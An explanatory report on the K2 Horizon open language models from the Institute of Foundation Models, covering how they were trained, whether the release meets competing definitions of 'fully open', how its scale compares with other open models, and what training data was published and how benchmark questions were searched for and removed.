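# K2 Horizon's release of training data, code and intermediate checkpoints

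## The six models and how they were trained

The Institute of Foundation Models (IFM) in Abu Dhabi released K2 Horizon, a family of six large language models with 0.9 billion to 375 billion parameters, on 3 September 2026. Some developers let anyone download their finished models but disclose little about how they built them. IFM promised to also release the training data, the code, the methods, and intermediate checkpoints, which are copies of a model saved during training. IFM's founder, Eric Xing, told the Reuters journalist Leo Marchandon that researchers can use these to retrace how the models developed and reproduce the results. How far that is true depends partly on what "fully open" means, which is disputed, and partly on the date, because some of the material came out only after launch day. The fullest account is a long technical report by the institute's K2 Team, *K2-Horizon* (2026).

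IFM is part of the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence (MBZUAI), of which Xing is president. The university formally launched the institute on 22 May 2025, when it added a laboratory in Sunnyvale, Silicon Valley, to those in Paris and Abu Dhabi (MBZUAI, 2025). MBZUAI had already used the institute's name a year earlier, in *Large language model K2-65B launches globally* (2024).

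The practice of publishing the whole training process goes back further, to LLM360, a project of researchers at MBZUAI, the company Petuum and several American universities. *LLM360* (Liu, Qiao and colleagues, 2023) argued that developers who publish only final weights force everyone else to rediscover the details of training. The project released two models of 6.7 billion parameters, Amber and CrystalCoder, with code, data and 360 and 143 checkpoints respectively. K2-65B, nearly ten times as large, followed in May 2024. Its release included 140 intermediate checkpoints and the exact sequence of its 1.4 trillion tokens of training text (Liu, Tan and colleagues, 2025, *LLM360 K2*). *K2-Think* (Killian, Li and Sun, 2025) described the next model to carry the name, a reasoning system built on Qwen2.5, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba. IFM could therefore publish its own additions but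 not Qwen2.5's training data. In December 2025 the institute again had a large base model of its own, K2-V2, with 70 billion parameters and about 12 trillion tokens of pre-training (*K2-V2*, 2025). K2 Think V2, from January 2026, moved the reasoning system onto that base, and MBZUAI (2026) called it the first version open from end to end. K2 Horizon succeeds K2-V2 and applies the same approach to six models at once.

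### Parameters, tokens, steps and checkpoints

A language model is in effect a very large formula that takes in text and gives a probability for every possible next token. Tokens are words or parts of words from a fixed list called the vocabulary, which has 250,624 entries in five of the six K2 Horizon models. The adjustable numbers in the formula are called parameters, or weights.

Training adjusts those numbers to improve the model's predictions. The loss measures the error in these predictions. For a single token, it is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that came next, and for a longer text, it is the average of these values. A model that was always certain and right would have a loss of zero. Near the middle of its pre-training, the 375B model had an average loss of 0.88, which corresponds to a typical probability of about 41 percent for the right token.

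In each training step, the computers run the model on a batch of text, calculate whether raising or lowering each parameter would reduce the loss, and adjust all the parameters slightly in those directions. A setting called the learning rate controls the size of the adjustments. The 375B model was trained on about 33.6 million tokens per batch for 450,000 steps, or 15.1 trillion tokens in total. A checkpoint is a file of all the parameters as they stood after a particular step. Developers save checkpoints mainly so that they can resume from a recent copy when a machine fails or the loss suddenly jumps. Outsiders can use them to examine the model at different points in training.

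Four of the six models are dense, meaning that they use every parameter in the body of the network to process each token. The other two are mixture-of-experts models. In most of their layers, a set of parallel blocks called "experts" replaces one large block of parameters, and a small router chooses a few experts for each token. In the 375B model, each of these layers has 192 experts, from which the router picks eight, plus one more that processes every token. The model therefore stores 375 billion parameters but uses only about 23 billion for each token, which is why its full name is 375B-A23B, where "A" stands for "active". The amount of computation depends mainly on the active parameters, while the memory needed to hold the model depends on the total number.

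The 36B-A4B model also uses routing inside attention, the mechanism by which a model draws on earlier tokens. In this design, which the K2 Team calls Mixture-of-Value Attention, the model picks four of 64 blocks that compute the content passed on from each token. The release allows a close comparison with a dense model, the 32B, which has a similar total size and was trained on the same data but uses about seven times as many parameters per token. In the K2 Team's own measurements, the sparse model equals the dense one or comes within a few points of it on every benchmark.

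| Model | Architecture | All parameters (billions) | Without vocabulary tables (billions) | Active per token, without vocabulary tables (billions) | Pre-training tokens (trillions) | Longest context in training (tokens) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9B | Dense | 1.08 | 0.88 | 0.88 | 5.03 | 128k |
| 3.7B | Dense | 5.06 | 3.78 | 3.78 | 21.92 | 512k |
| 7B | Dense | 9.00 | 6.95 | 6.95 | 21.92 | 512k |
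| 32B | Dense | 34.8 | 32.2 | 32.2 | 21.92 | 512k |
| 36B-A4B | Mixture of experts | 37.4 | 36.2 | 4.7 | 21.92 | 512k |
| 375B-A23B | Mixture of experts | 379.2 | 376.1 | 23.6 | 15.10 | 512k |

The names understate the size of the small models because they leave out the vocabulary tables, which store one list of numbers for reading each token and another for predicting it. These tables make up less than one percent of the parameters in the 375B model but a quarter of those in the 3.7B, and the "7B" model has nine billion parameters in total. MBZUAI (2026) intends the smallest model for watches and glasses, the 3.7B and 7B for phones and similar devices, the 32B and 36B-A4B for local computers and a company's own servers, and the 375B for large business deployments.

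### From pre-training to the finished model

The 375B flagship was trained in stages, each starting from the result of the one before. Pre-training, the first stage, took most of the computation. The model learned to predict the next token in sequences of 8,192 tokens from web pages, code, mathematics, scientific papers and texts in many languages. About 10 trillion tokens of the pre-training data were synthetic, or written by other models. The flagship trained on 7.05 trillion tokens from one data mix, then 8.05 trillion from a revised mix with a larger share of web text.

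The 3.7B, 7B, 32B and 36B-A4B models were pre-trained on the same corpus of about 22 trillion tokens, using the same recipe. The 3.7B and 36B-A4B models were trained on identical batches at every step, as were the 7B and 32B models. Any difference between the models in either pair at the end of pre-training therefore cannot come from the data or its order.

A developer can hardly afford to repeat runs of this length with better settings, so the K2 Team settled the main choices beforehand in small experiments. For the learning rate it found that the best peak value η falls roughly with the square root of the number N of active parameters, leaving out the vocabulary tables:

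η ∝ 1/√N

A model with four times as many active parameters should thus be trained at half the learning rate. The 3.7B and 36B-A4B models have similar active parameter counts and used the same peak rate, 0.0004, while the flagship used 0.00014. For every model except the 0.9B, the K2 Team kept the rate at its peak throughout pre-training and then averaged the last few checkpoints. This has a similar effect to lowering the rate gradually towards the end, as many training runs do.

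Next came mid-training, on about 1.9 trillion tokens of more carefully chosen text. The task was still to predict the next token, but the context grew, that is, the amount of text the model can take into account at once. For the flagship the four stages were:

1. a context of 32k tokens, with 1.09 trillion tokens of training text
2. 128k tokens, with 0.50 trillion
3. 512k tokens, with 0.12 trillion
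4. 512k tokens again, with 0.20 trillion

(Here k stands for 1,024.) Most of the training happened at the shortest of these lengths. Very long sequences take a lot of computation and good long documents are scarce, which probably explains the small budgets of the later stages. *K2-V2* had already described both difficulties. Longer contexts also required a change in how the model tracks word order. It represents each token's position as a set of rotations, and the K2 Team slowed these rotations as the context grew so that positions far apart would remain distinguishable.

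The content of the data shifted too, towards long documents, reasoning, code, instructions and agent trajectories, which are records of a model working through a task with tools such as a search engine or a command line. The K2 Team introduced these in the first mid-training stage instead of reserving them for post-training. Researchers who want a plain "base model", one that has only learned to continue text, should be careful with the mid-training checkpoints, because these have already been trained on chat and agent data. The K2 Team warns that this gives them an advantage in comparisons with other developers' base models. The gains during mid-training were uneven. Between the end of the first stage and the end of the fourth, the flagship's score rose from 70.7 to 84.9 on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, but only from 89.1 to 89.5 on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge.

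Post-training began with reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and learns from the scores it receives. The K2 Team made five copies of the final mid-training checkpoint and trained each in one field: search, knowledge work, tool use, scientific reasoning, and following instructions, which included declining questions beyond the model's knowledge. *K2-Horizon* calls these copies "experts", but this report calls them "specialists" to avoid confusion with the experts inside a single model. The team trained them separately because improving a model in one field can make it worse in another when it trains on all of them together, and because different groups could then use different computers and settings.

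The method is a variant of Group Relative Policy Optimization. For each task the model makes a group of attempts, between 8 and 128 depending on the field, and a checking program or another model gives each attempt i a score rᵢ. The algorithm then computes how far the attempt stands above or below its group:

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of the group) / standard deviation of the group

The update makes the model's choices in that attempt more likely if A is positive and less likely if A is negative. The algorithm drops any group in which every attempt earns the same score, because such a group doesn't show which choices were better. This training raised the average score of the knowledge-work specialist, which had to produce finished files such as documents and tables, from 69.3 to 80.3 percent.

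The team then combined the five specialists by weight merging, which is arithmetic on their parameters and takes a few minutes. For most parameters, the team took the value before reinforcement learning and added the average change from the specialists that had changed it by more than a tiny threshold. If only one specialist changed a parameter, the merged model keeps that change in full, whereas averaging over all five would shrink it to a fifth. Some parts of the network process every token, so all the specialists change them, and for these the team used a more elaborate method that allows for the overlap.

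Merging kept most but not all of what the specialists had learned. On a test of banking tasks, the model scored 11.0 before reinforcement learning, the tool-use specialist scored 24.0, and the merged model scored 19.5. On BrowseComp, a test of difficult web searches, the merged model scored 68.1, higher than the search specialist's 62.5.

Supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learned by imitating worked examples, came last. The team used 330 billion tokens of examples aimed at weaknesses it had found in the merged model, such as trouble with unfamiliar formats for agent tasks. It left in examples with wrong outcomes for the first 280 billion tokens, then lowered the learning rate and used only correct examples for the final 50 billion. Reinforcement learning and fine-tuning together took 13.3 days for the flagship, 8.6 of them for fine-tuning.

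The 3.7B and 7B models followed much the same path, with a short extra stage at the end to stop them from repeating themselves endlessly in long outputs. The 0.9B differs most. It has a vocabulary of only 64,256 tokens, was trained on far less text, stopped at a context of 128k after a shorter mid-training, and finished by learning from several teacher models instead of by supervised fine-tuning. The 32B and 36B-A4B skipped reinforcement learning and went straight from mid-training to fine-tuning. This limits what one can learn by comparing the finished models. The four models from 3.7B to 36B-A4B differ mainly in size and architecture up to the end of mid-training, but only the two smaller ones then had reinforcement learning.

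## What "fully open" means and when the release met it

Developers have used "fully open" to describe releases with quite different contents, and several groups have tried to define what such a release should include. Their definitions agree on final weights and mostly on code, but differ on training data and intermediate checkpoints, which are the parts of K2 Horizon that IFM released late or incompletely.

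### The competing definitions

The weakest standard in common use is open weights, under which a developer lets people download a model's final parameters, normally with enough code to run them. Users can then run the model on their own computers, fine-tune it and examine its internals, but they can't inspect its training data. Xing wanted K2 Horizon to go further, and told Reuters that the release was meant to set "a reference point for what a truly open model release can look like" (published in The Express Tribune as *Abu Dhabi AI institute releases fully open-source models with training data, code*, 2026).

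A stricter standard comes from the Open Source Initiative (OSI), the organisation that maintains the usual definition of open-source software. In October 2024 it published version 1.0 of its Open Source AI Definition. The starting point is the same as for software: anyone should be free to use, study, modify and share the system for any purpose without asking permission. To make that possible, a developer has to provide three things:

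- **Data information:** a description detailed enough for a skilled person to build a substantially equivalent system. It must cover all the training data, including data that the developer cannot share, and explain where the data came from and how the developer selected, labelled and filtered them. The developer must also list every source that is publicly available or obtainable from third parties, even for a fee.
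- **Code:** the complete source code for processing the data and for training and running the model.
- **Parameters:** the weights. The OSI mentions intermediate checkpoints only as an example of what a developer might include.

A developer can therefore meet the OSI's definition without publishing any training documents. The K2 Team, for instance, trained partly on ClueWeb, a web crawl that Carnegie Mellon University supplies to researchers under a signed agreement. For such a source, the definition only requires the developer to say what it is and how to get it.

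This was the most disputed part of the definition. The OSI argued that copyright and privacy laws often forbid developers to redistribute data they may lawfully train on, and that a stricter rule would confine open-source AI to a niche. Critics, including Bradley Kuhn of the Software Freedom Conservancy, replied that the rule weakens the meaning of "open source", because people cannot properly study or alter a system whose data they cannot see. Which side is right depends on the purpose. A good description of the data may be enough to train a similar model, given the money, but finding out whether a particular web page or exam question was in the training text requires searching the text itself.

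*The Model Openness Framework* (Matt White and colleagues, 2024) sorts releases into three classes, each of which includes everything in the class below. Class III, the lowest, requires a developer to publish the architecture, the final parameters, a technical report, evaluation results, and short descriptions of the model and its data. Class II adds the evaluation data and the code for training, running and evaluating the model. Class I, which the paper calls "open science", adds the training datasets, the code that processed them, intermediate checkpoints and a research paper.

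The LLM360 project, from which K2 Horizon descends, set the most demanding standard. Its 2023 paper asked developers to publish all training code and data, model checkpoints and intermediate results. On Hugging Face, where most developers publish their models, IFM still describes LLM360 as releasing "all model checkpoints, code, and data". In *K2-Horizon*, the K2 Team also invokes the LLM360 definition but words it more narrowly, taking it to mean the full development history: checkpoints from every training stage, pre-training data, training logs, and all code for training, evaluation and infrastructure.

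The word "pre-training" limits which data the newer wording covers. LLM360's first models got most of their training in that stage, so "all data" and "pre-training data" meant nearly the same thing for them. The K2 Horizon flagship, however, learned much of its behaviour as an agent in mid-training and fine-tuning. A developer could withhold all the text from those stages and still satisfy the newer wording.

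| Standard | Training data | Code | Checkpoints |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open weights | None | Enough to run the model | Final |
| OSI definition 1.0 | Full description and list of sources | Data processing, training, running | Final |
| Openness Framework, Class III | Short description | Architecture | Final |
| Openness Framework, Class II | Short description | Training, running, evaluation | Final |
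| Openness Framework, Class I | The datasets | Also data processing | Final and intermediate |
| LLM360, 2023 wording | All datasets | All training code | Final and intermediate |
| LLM360, K2 Team's wording | Pre-training datasets | Training, evaluation, infrastructure | Every training stage |

### What IFM had published at launch

MBZUAI said in its press release of 3 September that every model already came with weights, code, training data and methodology. Hector Liu, who directs IFM's Silicon Valley laboratory, added that developers could "verify every claim we make along the way". In its own announcement that day, IFM promised only "training data or detailed data-construction recipes", with recipes replacing data it could not redistribute. The OSI's definition allows this substitution, but LLM360's original one does not.

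IFM gave a third version in the model cards, the descriptive pages that accompany each model on Hugging Face. On the flagship's card, it wrote that it had released the final checkpoint and that the intermediate checkpoints, data and training code "will be released". The same sentence appears on the cards for *K2-Horizon-375B-A23B-FP8*, IFM's compressed copy of the flagship, and *K2-Horizon-MoVA-36B-A4B*, the sparse mid-sized model.

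The smaller models were further along, at least according to their model cards. IFM's *K2-Horizon-7B-GGUF*, the card for another converted copy, described the 7B's intermediate checkpoints as released and its data, recipe and training code as public. However, it named only the checkpoints from the ends of training stages, so "released" may have meant a handful of files. For the smallest model, IFM's *K2-Horizon-0.9B-GGUF* named two intermediate checkpoints, both from mid-training, and described the data and code as still to come.

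The 32B model was unfinished. IFM labelled it "Stage1" and noted in *K2-Horizon-32B-Stage1-FP8* that the final checkpoint was still to come. The unfinished 32B scored lower than the 7B on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a test of command-line work (36.6 to 39.1), and on a test of banking tasks (22.5 to 25.8), though it did better on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions. Anyone who downloaded or tested the 32B in September was therefore working with a different model from the one the K2 Team evaluated in November. The comparison between the dense 32B and the sparse 36B-A4B only makes sense with the later weights.

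KIberblick (2026), a German-language website about AI, checked these promises the day after launch in *K2 Horizon: sechs Modelle unter Apache 2.0*. It noticed the disagreement between the 7B and 375B cards and tried the cards' links to two datasets, one for pre-training and one for mid-training. Both links returned HTTP error 401, "unauthorised", and neither dataset appeared among the 17 that IFM listed publicly. KIberblick thought IFM had announced more than it had yet delivered, but did not accuse it of deception. It advised readers who needed reproducibility to check for themselves before relying on the headline.

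The error does not show whether IFM had uploaded anything to those two addresses, because Hugging Face returns the same code to outsiders whether a dataset is private or does not exist. Some data had begun to appear elsewhere by 3 September, when the page for *TxT360 v2*, a collection of web and question-answering text, displayed rows of documents with their web addresses and crawl dates. The page also listed four companion datasets under names that match the later inventory. One of these, IFM's *SFT-Reasoning*, had a full description on its own page that day, but Hugging Face could not detect any data files there.

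KIberblick was right that the linked datasets were inaccessible, though not all the training data were missing. IFM seems to have been partway through uploading them under new names that its model cards did not yet link to. A page that displays sample rows doesn't prove that every file of a five-terabyte dataset was in place. On 4 September, someone following the model cards would have found working weights but broken data links.

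At launch, the flagship was an open-weight model by the definitions above. It failed the OSI's test because IFM had not yet released the training code. It arguably missed even Class III of the Openness Framework, which calls for a technical report, because IFM's model cards listed only the launch blog post as the work to cite. The 7B came closer, but the links to its data did not work, even though its card described the data as public.

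### The November inventory

The K2 Team's technical report, two months later, opens with an inventory of what people can download:

- 380 checkpoints
- logs of 58 training runs
- 17 code repositories
- 23 quantized builds
- 21.6 terabytes of training data in five datasets

The checkpoints and logs now covered all six models. For four of the models, IFM had only promised them or named a couple of them in September.

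| Model | Checkpoints | Logged training runs | Size of final weights (gigabytes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9B | 36 | 11 | 2.2 |
| 3.7B | 68 | 11 | 10 |
| 7B | 70 | 14 | 18 |
| 32B | 69 | 7 | 70 |
| 36B-A4B | 69 | 7 | 75 |
| 375B-A23B | 68 | 8 | 758 |

The quantized builds are copies of the models that use fewer bits per parameter, so they fit on cheaper hardware. Anyone with the final weights could make them, and they add nothing to what outsiders can learn about training. Only someone who repeated the training run could produce the checkpoints, which are also the largest part of the release. If each of the flagship's 68 checkpoints is as large as its final weights, together they occupy about 52 terabytes, more than twice as much as all the published training data.

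The code covers more of the process than developers usually disclose. Besides the framework for pre-training and mid-training (xLLM), the K2 Team published its system for reinforcement learning (RL360), its evaluation program (Eval360) and the programs that generated and filtered data. The stated count is 17 repositories, but the list below it has 18 entries, including IFM's adaptation of llama.cpp, an existing program for running models. The discrepancy is trivial, and repository counts measure openness poorly anyway, since one complete training framework is more useful to a researcher than several small scripts.

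The data are the weakest part of the inventory. All five datasets belong to pre-training:

| Dataset | Contents | Size (terabytes) |
|---|---|---|
| TxT360-v2 | Web and question-answering text | 5.29 |
| Math-Reasoning | Solutions, rewrites and dialogue | 4.46 |
| Code-Reasoning | Code reasoning and programming tasks | 3.28 |
| SFT-Reasoning | Instruction following | 0.16 |
| Pretrain-Behaviors | Reasoning, planning, games, rewrites | 8.37 |

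For mid-training and post-training, the K2 Team offers pipelines for regenerating the data. In September, the model cards had linked to a mid-training dataset by name. IFM may have changed its plans, or the link may have been a placeholder. Either way, the "or" in IFM's announcement allowed it to release pipelines instead of the data. The five datasets do not appear to cover all of pre-training either, since none of their descriptions mentions the scientific papers or multilingual text that the models were also trained on.

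A pipeline gives outsiders more than the OSI's description would, because they can run it and inspect every filter and prompt. It still gives them less than the dataset, because language models generate text partly at random. A second run with the same prompts produces different text, which nobody can search to find what K2 Horizon was trained on.

IFM has continued to add to the release since then. On 6 December the Japanese website Local Model Watch reported on new add-ons called Uno-Plus, which speed up text generation (*IFM K2-Horizonシリーズ向け推測デコーディング適応器Uno-Plus公開*, 2026). They do not change how much of the models' training is public.

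How the November release fares depends on the standard:

| Standard | Flagship on 4 September | All six models in November |
|---|---|---|
| Open weights | Met | Met |
| OSI definition 1.0 | Not met | Probably met |
| Openness Framework | Class III at most | Class II, and most of Class I |
| LLM360, K2 Team's wording | Not met | Met, apart from gaps in pre-training data |
| LLM360, 2023 wording | Not met | Not met |

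The release probably meets the OSI's definition, but the definition's central test is hard to apply. It asks whether a skilled person could build a "substantially equivalent" system from the published information. This is partly an empirical question, and answering it for the flagship would mean training a 375-billion-parameter model. The K2 Team documented its sources and pipelines in unusual detail, though, and if this release fails the test, few other large models are likely to pass.

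Whether the release meets Class I of the Openness Framework is less clear. IFM supplies the intermediate checkpoints, the processing code and the research paper, but datasets for only one of the three training stages. A lenient reader could count the pre-training data as "the datasets", since they make up most of the tokens. Requiring datasets for all three stages seems better, because many researchers will want to trace behaviours the models learned in the later stages.

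### Is it the largest fully open release?

In the headline of its press release, MBZUAI called K2 Horizon "the world's largest fully open AI models in history", but in the text it called K2 Horizon the largest fully open model *release*. The first claim seems to be about the size of a model, while the second could be about the size of the whole package. Checking either claim requires a definition of "fully open".

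Three other projects are natural comparisons because they also publish far more than weights. OLMo 3, released by the Allen Institute for AI in Seattle in November 2025, has models of up to 32 billion parameters. The institute published checkpoints, code and the datasets for every stage, including mid-training and post-training, which makes OLMo 3 more open than K2 Horizon on data. Apertus, released by EPFL, ETH Zurich and the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre in September 2025, reaches 70 billion parameters. Its developers trained it on publicly available sources and published checkpoints, training code and data preparation scripts. Marin, which began at Stanford University, also has a 32-billion-parameter model. It stands out because its researchers plan and record their experiments in public as they work, including the failures.

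K2 Horizon's flagship has more than five times as many parameters as the biggest of these. It is also about twice the size of BLOOM, a 176-billion-parameter model that an international collaboration released in 2022 with intermediate checkpoints and part of its data.

Parameter counts flatter mixture-of-experts models, however, and for some purposes the amount of computation in training is a fairer measure of scale. A common estimate is

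C ≈ 6 × N × D

where C is the number of arithmetic operations, N the number of active parameters and D the number of training tokens. For the flagship's pre-training this gives 6 × 23.6 billion × 15.1 trillion, or about 2.1 × 10²⁴ operations. The same formula gives these rough figures for the others:

| Model | Total parameters (billions) | Active parameters (billions) | Pre-training tokens (trillions) | Estimated operations (10²⁴) |
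|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 3 32B | 32 | 32 | about 6 | 1.2 |
| Marin 32B | 32 | 32 | 6.4 | 1.2 |
| K2 Horizon 375B-A23B | 376 | 23.6 | 15.1 | 2.1 |
| K2 Horizon 32B | 32 | 32 | 21.9 | 4.2 |
| K2-V2 | 70 | 70 | about 12 | 5.0 |
| Apertus 70B | 70 | 70 | 15 | 6.3 |

The flagship is not the largest fully open model on this measure, because Apertus took about three times as much computation, and two of IFM's own models, K2-V2 and the dense 32B, also took more. The claim about the release as a whole is better supported, because pre-training all six K2 Horizon models took about 8.4 × 10²⁴ operations by this estimate, somewhat more than the 7.0 × 10²⁴ for Apertus's two models.

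Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Ultra is the hardest case, because MBZUAI's headline is false if that model counts as fully open. It has 550 billion parameters, 55 billion of them active, so it is larger than K2 Horizon's flagship by either count. It also took more computation to train if Nvidia used more than about 6.5 trillion tokens, which is very likely because the much smaller Nemotron 3 Nano was trained on 25 trillion.

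The K2 Team classes Nvidia's Nemotron as only "open-weight" on the flagship's model card and in the technical report, but Nvidia publishes more than weights. When it introduced the Nemotron 3 family in December 2025, it promised to release the weights, the training software, the recipes and all the data it had the right to redistribute. It had already published large pre-training datasets. HyperAI's *Nemotron-CC-v2 pre-training Dataset* describes one that combines eight recent snapshots of the web with text rephrased by another model and questions and answers in 15 additional languages.

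Nvidia's policy on data is similar to IFM's. Both developers publish the data they are allowed to release and describe the rest. The difference between IFM's five datasets and Nvidia's would hardly justify calling one model fully open and the other only open-weight. The developers differ more clearly in the training records they released. IFM published 380 checkpoints and the logs of 58 runs, whereas Nvidia does not appear to have published a comparable series for Nemotron 3 Ultra. Researchers can therefore study much of the Nvidia model's training data, but apparently not how the model changed during training.

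Which fully open model is the largest depends on the definition. If "fully open" requires intermediate checkpoints and logs but tolerates some missing data, K2 Horizon's flagship has the most parameters. This is roughly IFM's own standard, set by LLM360 and now worded by the K2 Team. If detailed data information, code and weights are enough, as under the OSI's definition, Nemotron 3 Ultra could be the largest instead, depending on how complete Nvidia's code and documentation are and whether its licence qualifies. If a developer has to publish the data from every stage, K2 Horizon doesn't qualify, and the largest is a much smaller model such as OLMo 3.

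MBZUAI made its claim on 3 September, when the flagship's intermediate checkpoints, data and training code were, according to IFM, still to be released. At that point the flagship was only an open-weight model, and it was smaller than Nemotron 3 Ultra.

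## The training data that can be downloaded, and what is missing

IFM has published 21.6 terabytes of training data, and it pre-trained four of the six models on about 22 trillion tokens. The first figure is the size of the compressed files, so the two can't be compared directly. A token of English averages about four characters, so 22 trillion tokens of plain text would fill roughly 90 terabytes before compression. The inventory is a separate count of all the tokens the K2 Team had prepared for training. Training may use some of these tokens several times and others not at all.

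By the estimate below, about half of the 22 trillion tokens came from IFM's five published datasets. Most of the rest came from datasets that other organisations publish. About a tenth came from two sources that outsiders may have trouble getting.

### The five datasets

| Dataset | Size (terabytes) | Subsets | Tokens, where the K2 Team gives counts (trillions) |
|---|---|---|---|
| TxT360-v2 | 5.29 | 3 | about 1.9, plus question-answering text |
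| Math-Reasoning | 4.46 | 5 | 3.3 |
| Code-Reasoning | 3.28 | 7 | at least 1.9 |
| SFT-Reasoning | 0.16 | 2 | 0.12 |
| Pretrain-Behaviors | 8.37 | 7 | at least 3.2 |

The token counts, which are sums of the figures *K2-Horizon* gives for the parts of each dataset, total at least 10.4 trillion. Downloading everything would take about two days on a one-gigabit connection, but researchers can also stream individual subsets from Hugging Face without storing them.

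TxT360-v2 is the only one of the five that consists mainly of text written by people. According to *TxT360 v2*, a typical record contains the text, its web address, the time of the crawl and the path of the original file in Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. Researchers can therefore check a document against the page as it was crawled.

Language models wrote most of the text in the other four datasets. Math-Reasoning starts from about 250 million problems, more than 80 percent of which were generated by programs using templates or similar procedures. It has 1.2 trillion tokens of worked solutions from two teacher models, 1.5 trillion tokens of those solutions rewritten as dialogues, 0.57 trillion tokens of study guides, and a small set of simulated tutoring sessions. Many problems therefore recur in several forms, and the dataset covers a narrower range of mathematics than its size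 suggests.

Code-Reasoning has 0.76 trillion tokens of programming tasks with solutions that include the reasoning, and 0.79 trillion of tasks with only the final answer. The rest includes records of how a model invented the tasks. It also includes an earlier version of the solutions, for which the K2 Team gives a document count (82 million) but no token count. It is unclear whether the dataset includes another 0.54 trillion tokens of especially long solutions. The K2 Team reserved these for mid-training, but wrote that it had released the "full" collection. If the dataset does include them, they are the only mid-training text in the release.

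Despite its name, the K2 Team used SFT-Reasoning in pre-training. SFT stands for supervised fine-tuning, and IFM's page for the dataset says it was prepared for that purpose. About two thirds of it comes from conversations that IFM first collected to fine-tune K2-V2, and the rest consists of writing tasks with checkable requirements, such as a word limit. IFM has not published the separate set of 330 billion tokens of examples used to fine-tune the flagship.

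Pretrain-Behaviors is the largest dataset. Four of its subsets contain 1.1 billion documents in which a model reasons, plans, analyses data or writes in a set genre, using web pages as source material. The K2 Team gives no token counts for the other three subsets, which include games and rewritten text.

### How the K2 Team selected the web text

The K2 Team's own web collection combines 19 sources. Some are small and carefully edited, such as Wikipedia, arXiv papers, court opinions and US patents, while Common Crawl, ClueWeb and HPLT are huge general crawls. The team processed the crawls as it did for K2-V2, by detecting each document's language, blocking unwanted web addresses, and removing junk lines, poor documents and personal information.

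The team then deleted duplicates across the whole collection. When two sources contained the same document, it kept the copy from the source ranked higher on a fixed list, with Wikipedia near the top and the crawls at the bottom. If another website had copied a Wikipedia article, only Wikipedia's version remained.

The next step was to sort the documents by quality. The K2 Team scored 7.75 billion of them, with 6.75 trillion tokens, using three classifiers, which are small programs trained to recognise good text. FineWeb-Edu rates how educational a document is. The second, fastText ELI5, looks for a resemblance to clear explanations like those on the Reddit forum "Explain Like I'm Five". PreSelect looks for the kind of text on which a model's loss best predicts its abilities. Fixed thresholds turned each score into a bucket from 0 to 19, and the highest of the three buckets decided the document's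 tier:

| Tier | Bucket | Documents (millions) | Tokens (billions) | Average tokens per document |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 19 | 947 | 980 | 1,034 |
| Medium-High | 18 | 771 | 915 | 1,188 |
| Medium | 12–17 | 3,323 | 3,278 | 986 |
| Medium-Low | 7–11 | 1,699 | 1,141 | 672 |
| Low | 0–6 | 1,011 | 440 | 435 |

A document that landed in buckets 4, 9 and 19 would thus enter the top tier, even though two classifiers rated it poorly. The K2 Team took this approach from Nvidia's Nemotron-CC. It helps keep the data varied, because a dry technical page that scores badly on one classifier can still qualify by scoring well on another. The drawback is that a mistake by one classifier is enough to put a poor document in the top tier. The team also labelled each document with one of 24 topics and one of 24 formats, so that it could filter by subject and compare mixes.

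TxT360-v2 almost certainly contains only the top two tiers, High and Medium-High. Its three subsets are called "web-high-nltk-qa", "web-high-medium" and "txt360-qa", and *K2-Horizon* mentions "web-high" and "web-high-medium" as training subsets produced by the scoring. The two tiers together have 1.9 trillion tokens, or 28 percent of the total.

The file sizes also suggest that TxT360-v2 does not hold all 6.75 trillion tokens. If it did, it would use less than 0.8 bytes per token. Math-Reasoning uses about 1.3, even though its text is probably more repetitive and should compress better than web pages. With 1.9 trillion tokens, TxT360-v2 would use at most 2.8 bytes per token, which is much more plausible.

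The other 4.9 trillion tokens were probably never part of pre-training, so someone who wants to reproduce a model doesn't need them. But their absence matters to anyone studying the filter, for example to find out whether it discards certain dialects or subjects, because only the documents that passed are public.

The published web text also differs slightly from the original pages. The K2 Team added one to five questions to each High-tier document of more than 300 words. These ask about the document's wording, such as how often a letter occurs or which words appear exactly three times. A program worked out the answers, so they should be right except where it misread the grammar or a name. The questions come after a separator, so a researcher who wants the original text can remove them. The "txt360-qa" subset also has question-and-answer text, but its passages duplicate web pages already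 in the corpus. The subset originated in the predecessor corpus, *TxT360*, which gained a question-answering part in version 1.1.

The dataset's page does not show whether TxT360-v2 includes the access-restricted ClueWeb crawl or the scientific papers from the web collection. Every record shown there has the source label "commoncrawl". Anyone who downloads the full files can find out by counting the source labels.

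*K2-Horizon* also recommends reading some of the data, which is a much simpler check. The team wrote a small tool called party that displays random documents from a corpus, and says it exposed many faults in their pipelines. IFM has released this tool too.

### Removing benchmark questions

A model that has already seen a test's questions can score higher than its abilities warrant. The K2 Team therefore searched all its training data for benchmark items, using a modified version of decon, a tool from the Allen Institute for AI. The search works as follows:

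1. The tool splits each benchmark item into a question, an answer and, if there is one, a passage to read.
2. It makes an index of every run of eight consecutive tokens in the questions. (The default is five, and the K2 Team raised it so that a match would need a longer overlap.)
3. It looks for these runs in each training document. When it finds one, it compares the neighbouring tokens one by one to see how far the match extends.
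4. It scores the overlap. Rare runs count for more than common phrases, and short items need a closer match than long ones. Copying a question without its answer earns a lower score than copying both.

The team deleted every document with a score of 0.85 or higher, including any harmless text around the match. The 88,625 deleted documents contained 197,149 matches, because one document can match many items. About 172,000 of the matches were near-exact copies, with scores of at least 0.95. MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, and its harder successor MMLU-Pro accounted for 85 percent of the matches. GPQA Diamond and the 2025 questions from AIME, a mathematics competition, had none. These totals exclude the SFT reasoning data and the Arabic corpus, where the team was still deleting documents when it compiled the totals. Those two sources had another 12,616 matches in 8,462 documents.

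These numbers are tiny relative to the corpus. The SFT reasoning data had the highest match rate, at about one document in 3,800.

The K2 Team acknowledges that the search cannot find paraphrased or translated benchmark questions. The first matching step requires eight identical tokens in a row, so changing every eighth token is enough to hide a question. This weakness matters more for K2 Horizon than for a corpus of ordinary web pages, because models rephrased or translated so much of its text. The search would probably catch an MMLU question quoted on a web page, but would probably miss it if a teacher model had reworded the page. The low counts are therefore good evidence that little verbatim copying remains, but weak evidence that the models were never trained on reworded or translated versions of the questions.

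The team searched the training text for questions from 208 benchmarks but deleted matches only for the 18 on which it reports results. Researchers who test K2 Horizon on any other benchmark should first check whether its questions appear in the training text, which they can do themselves for at least the published datasets.

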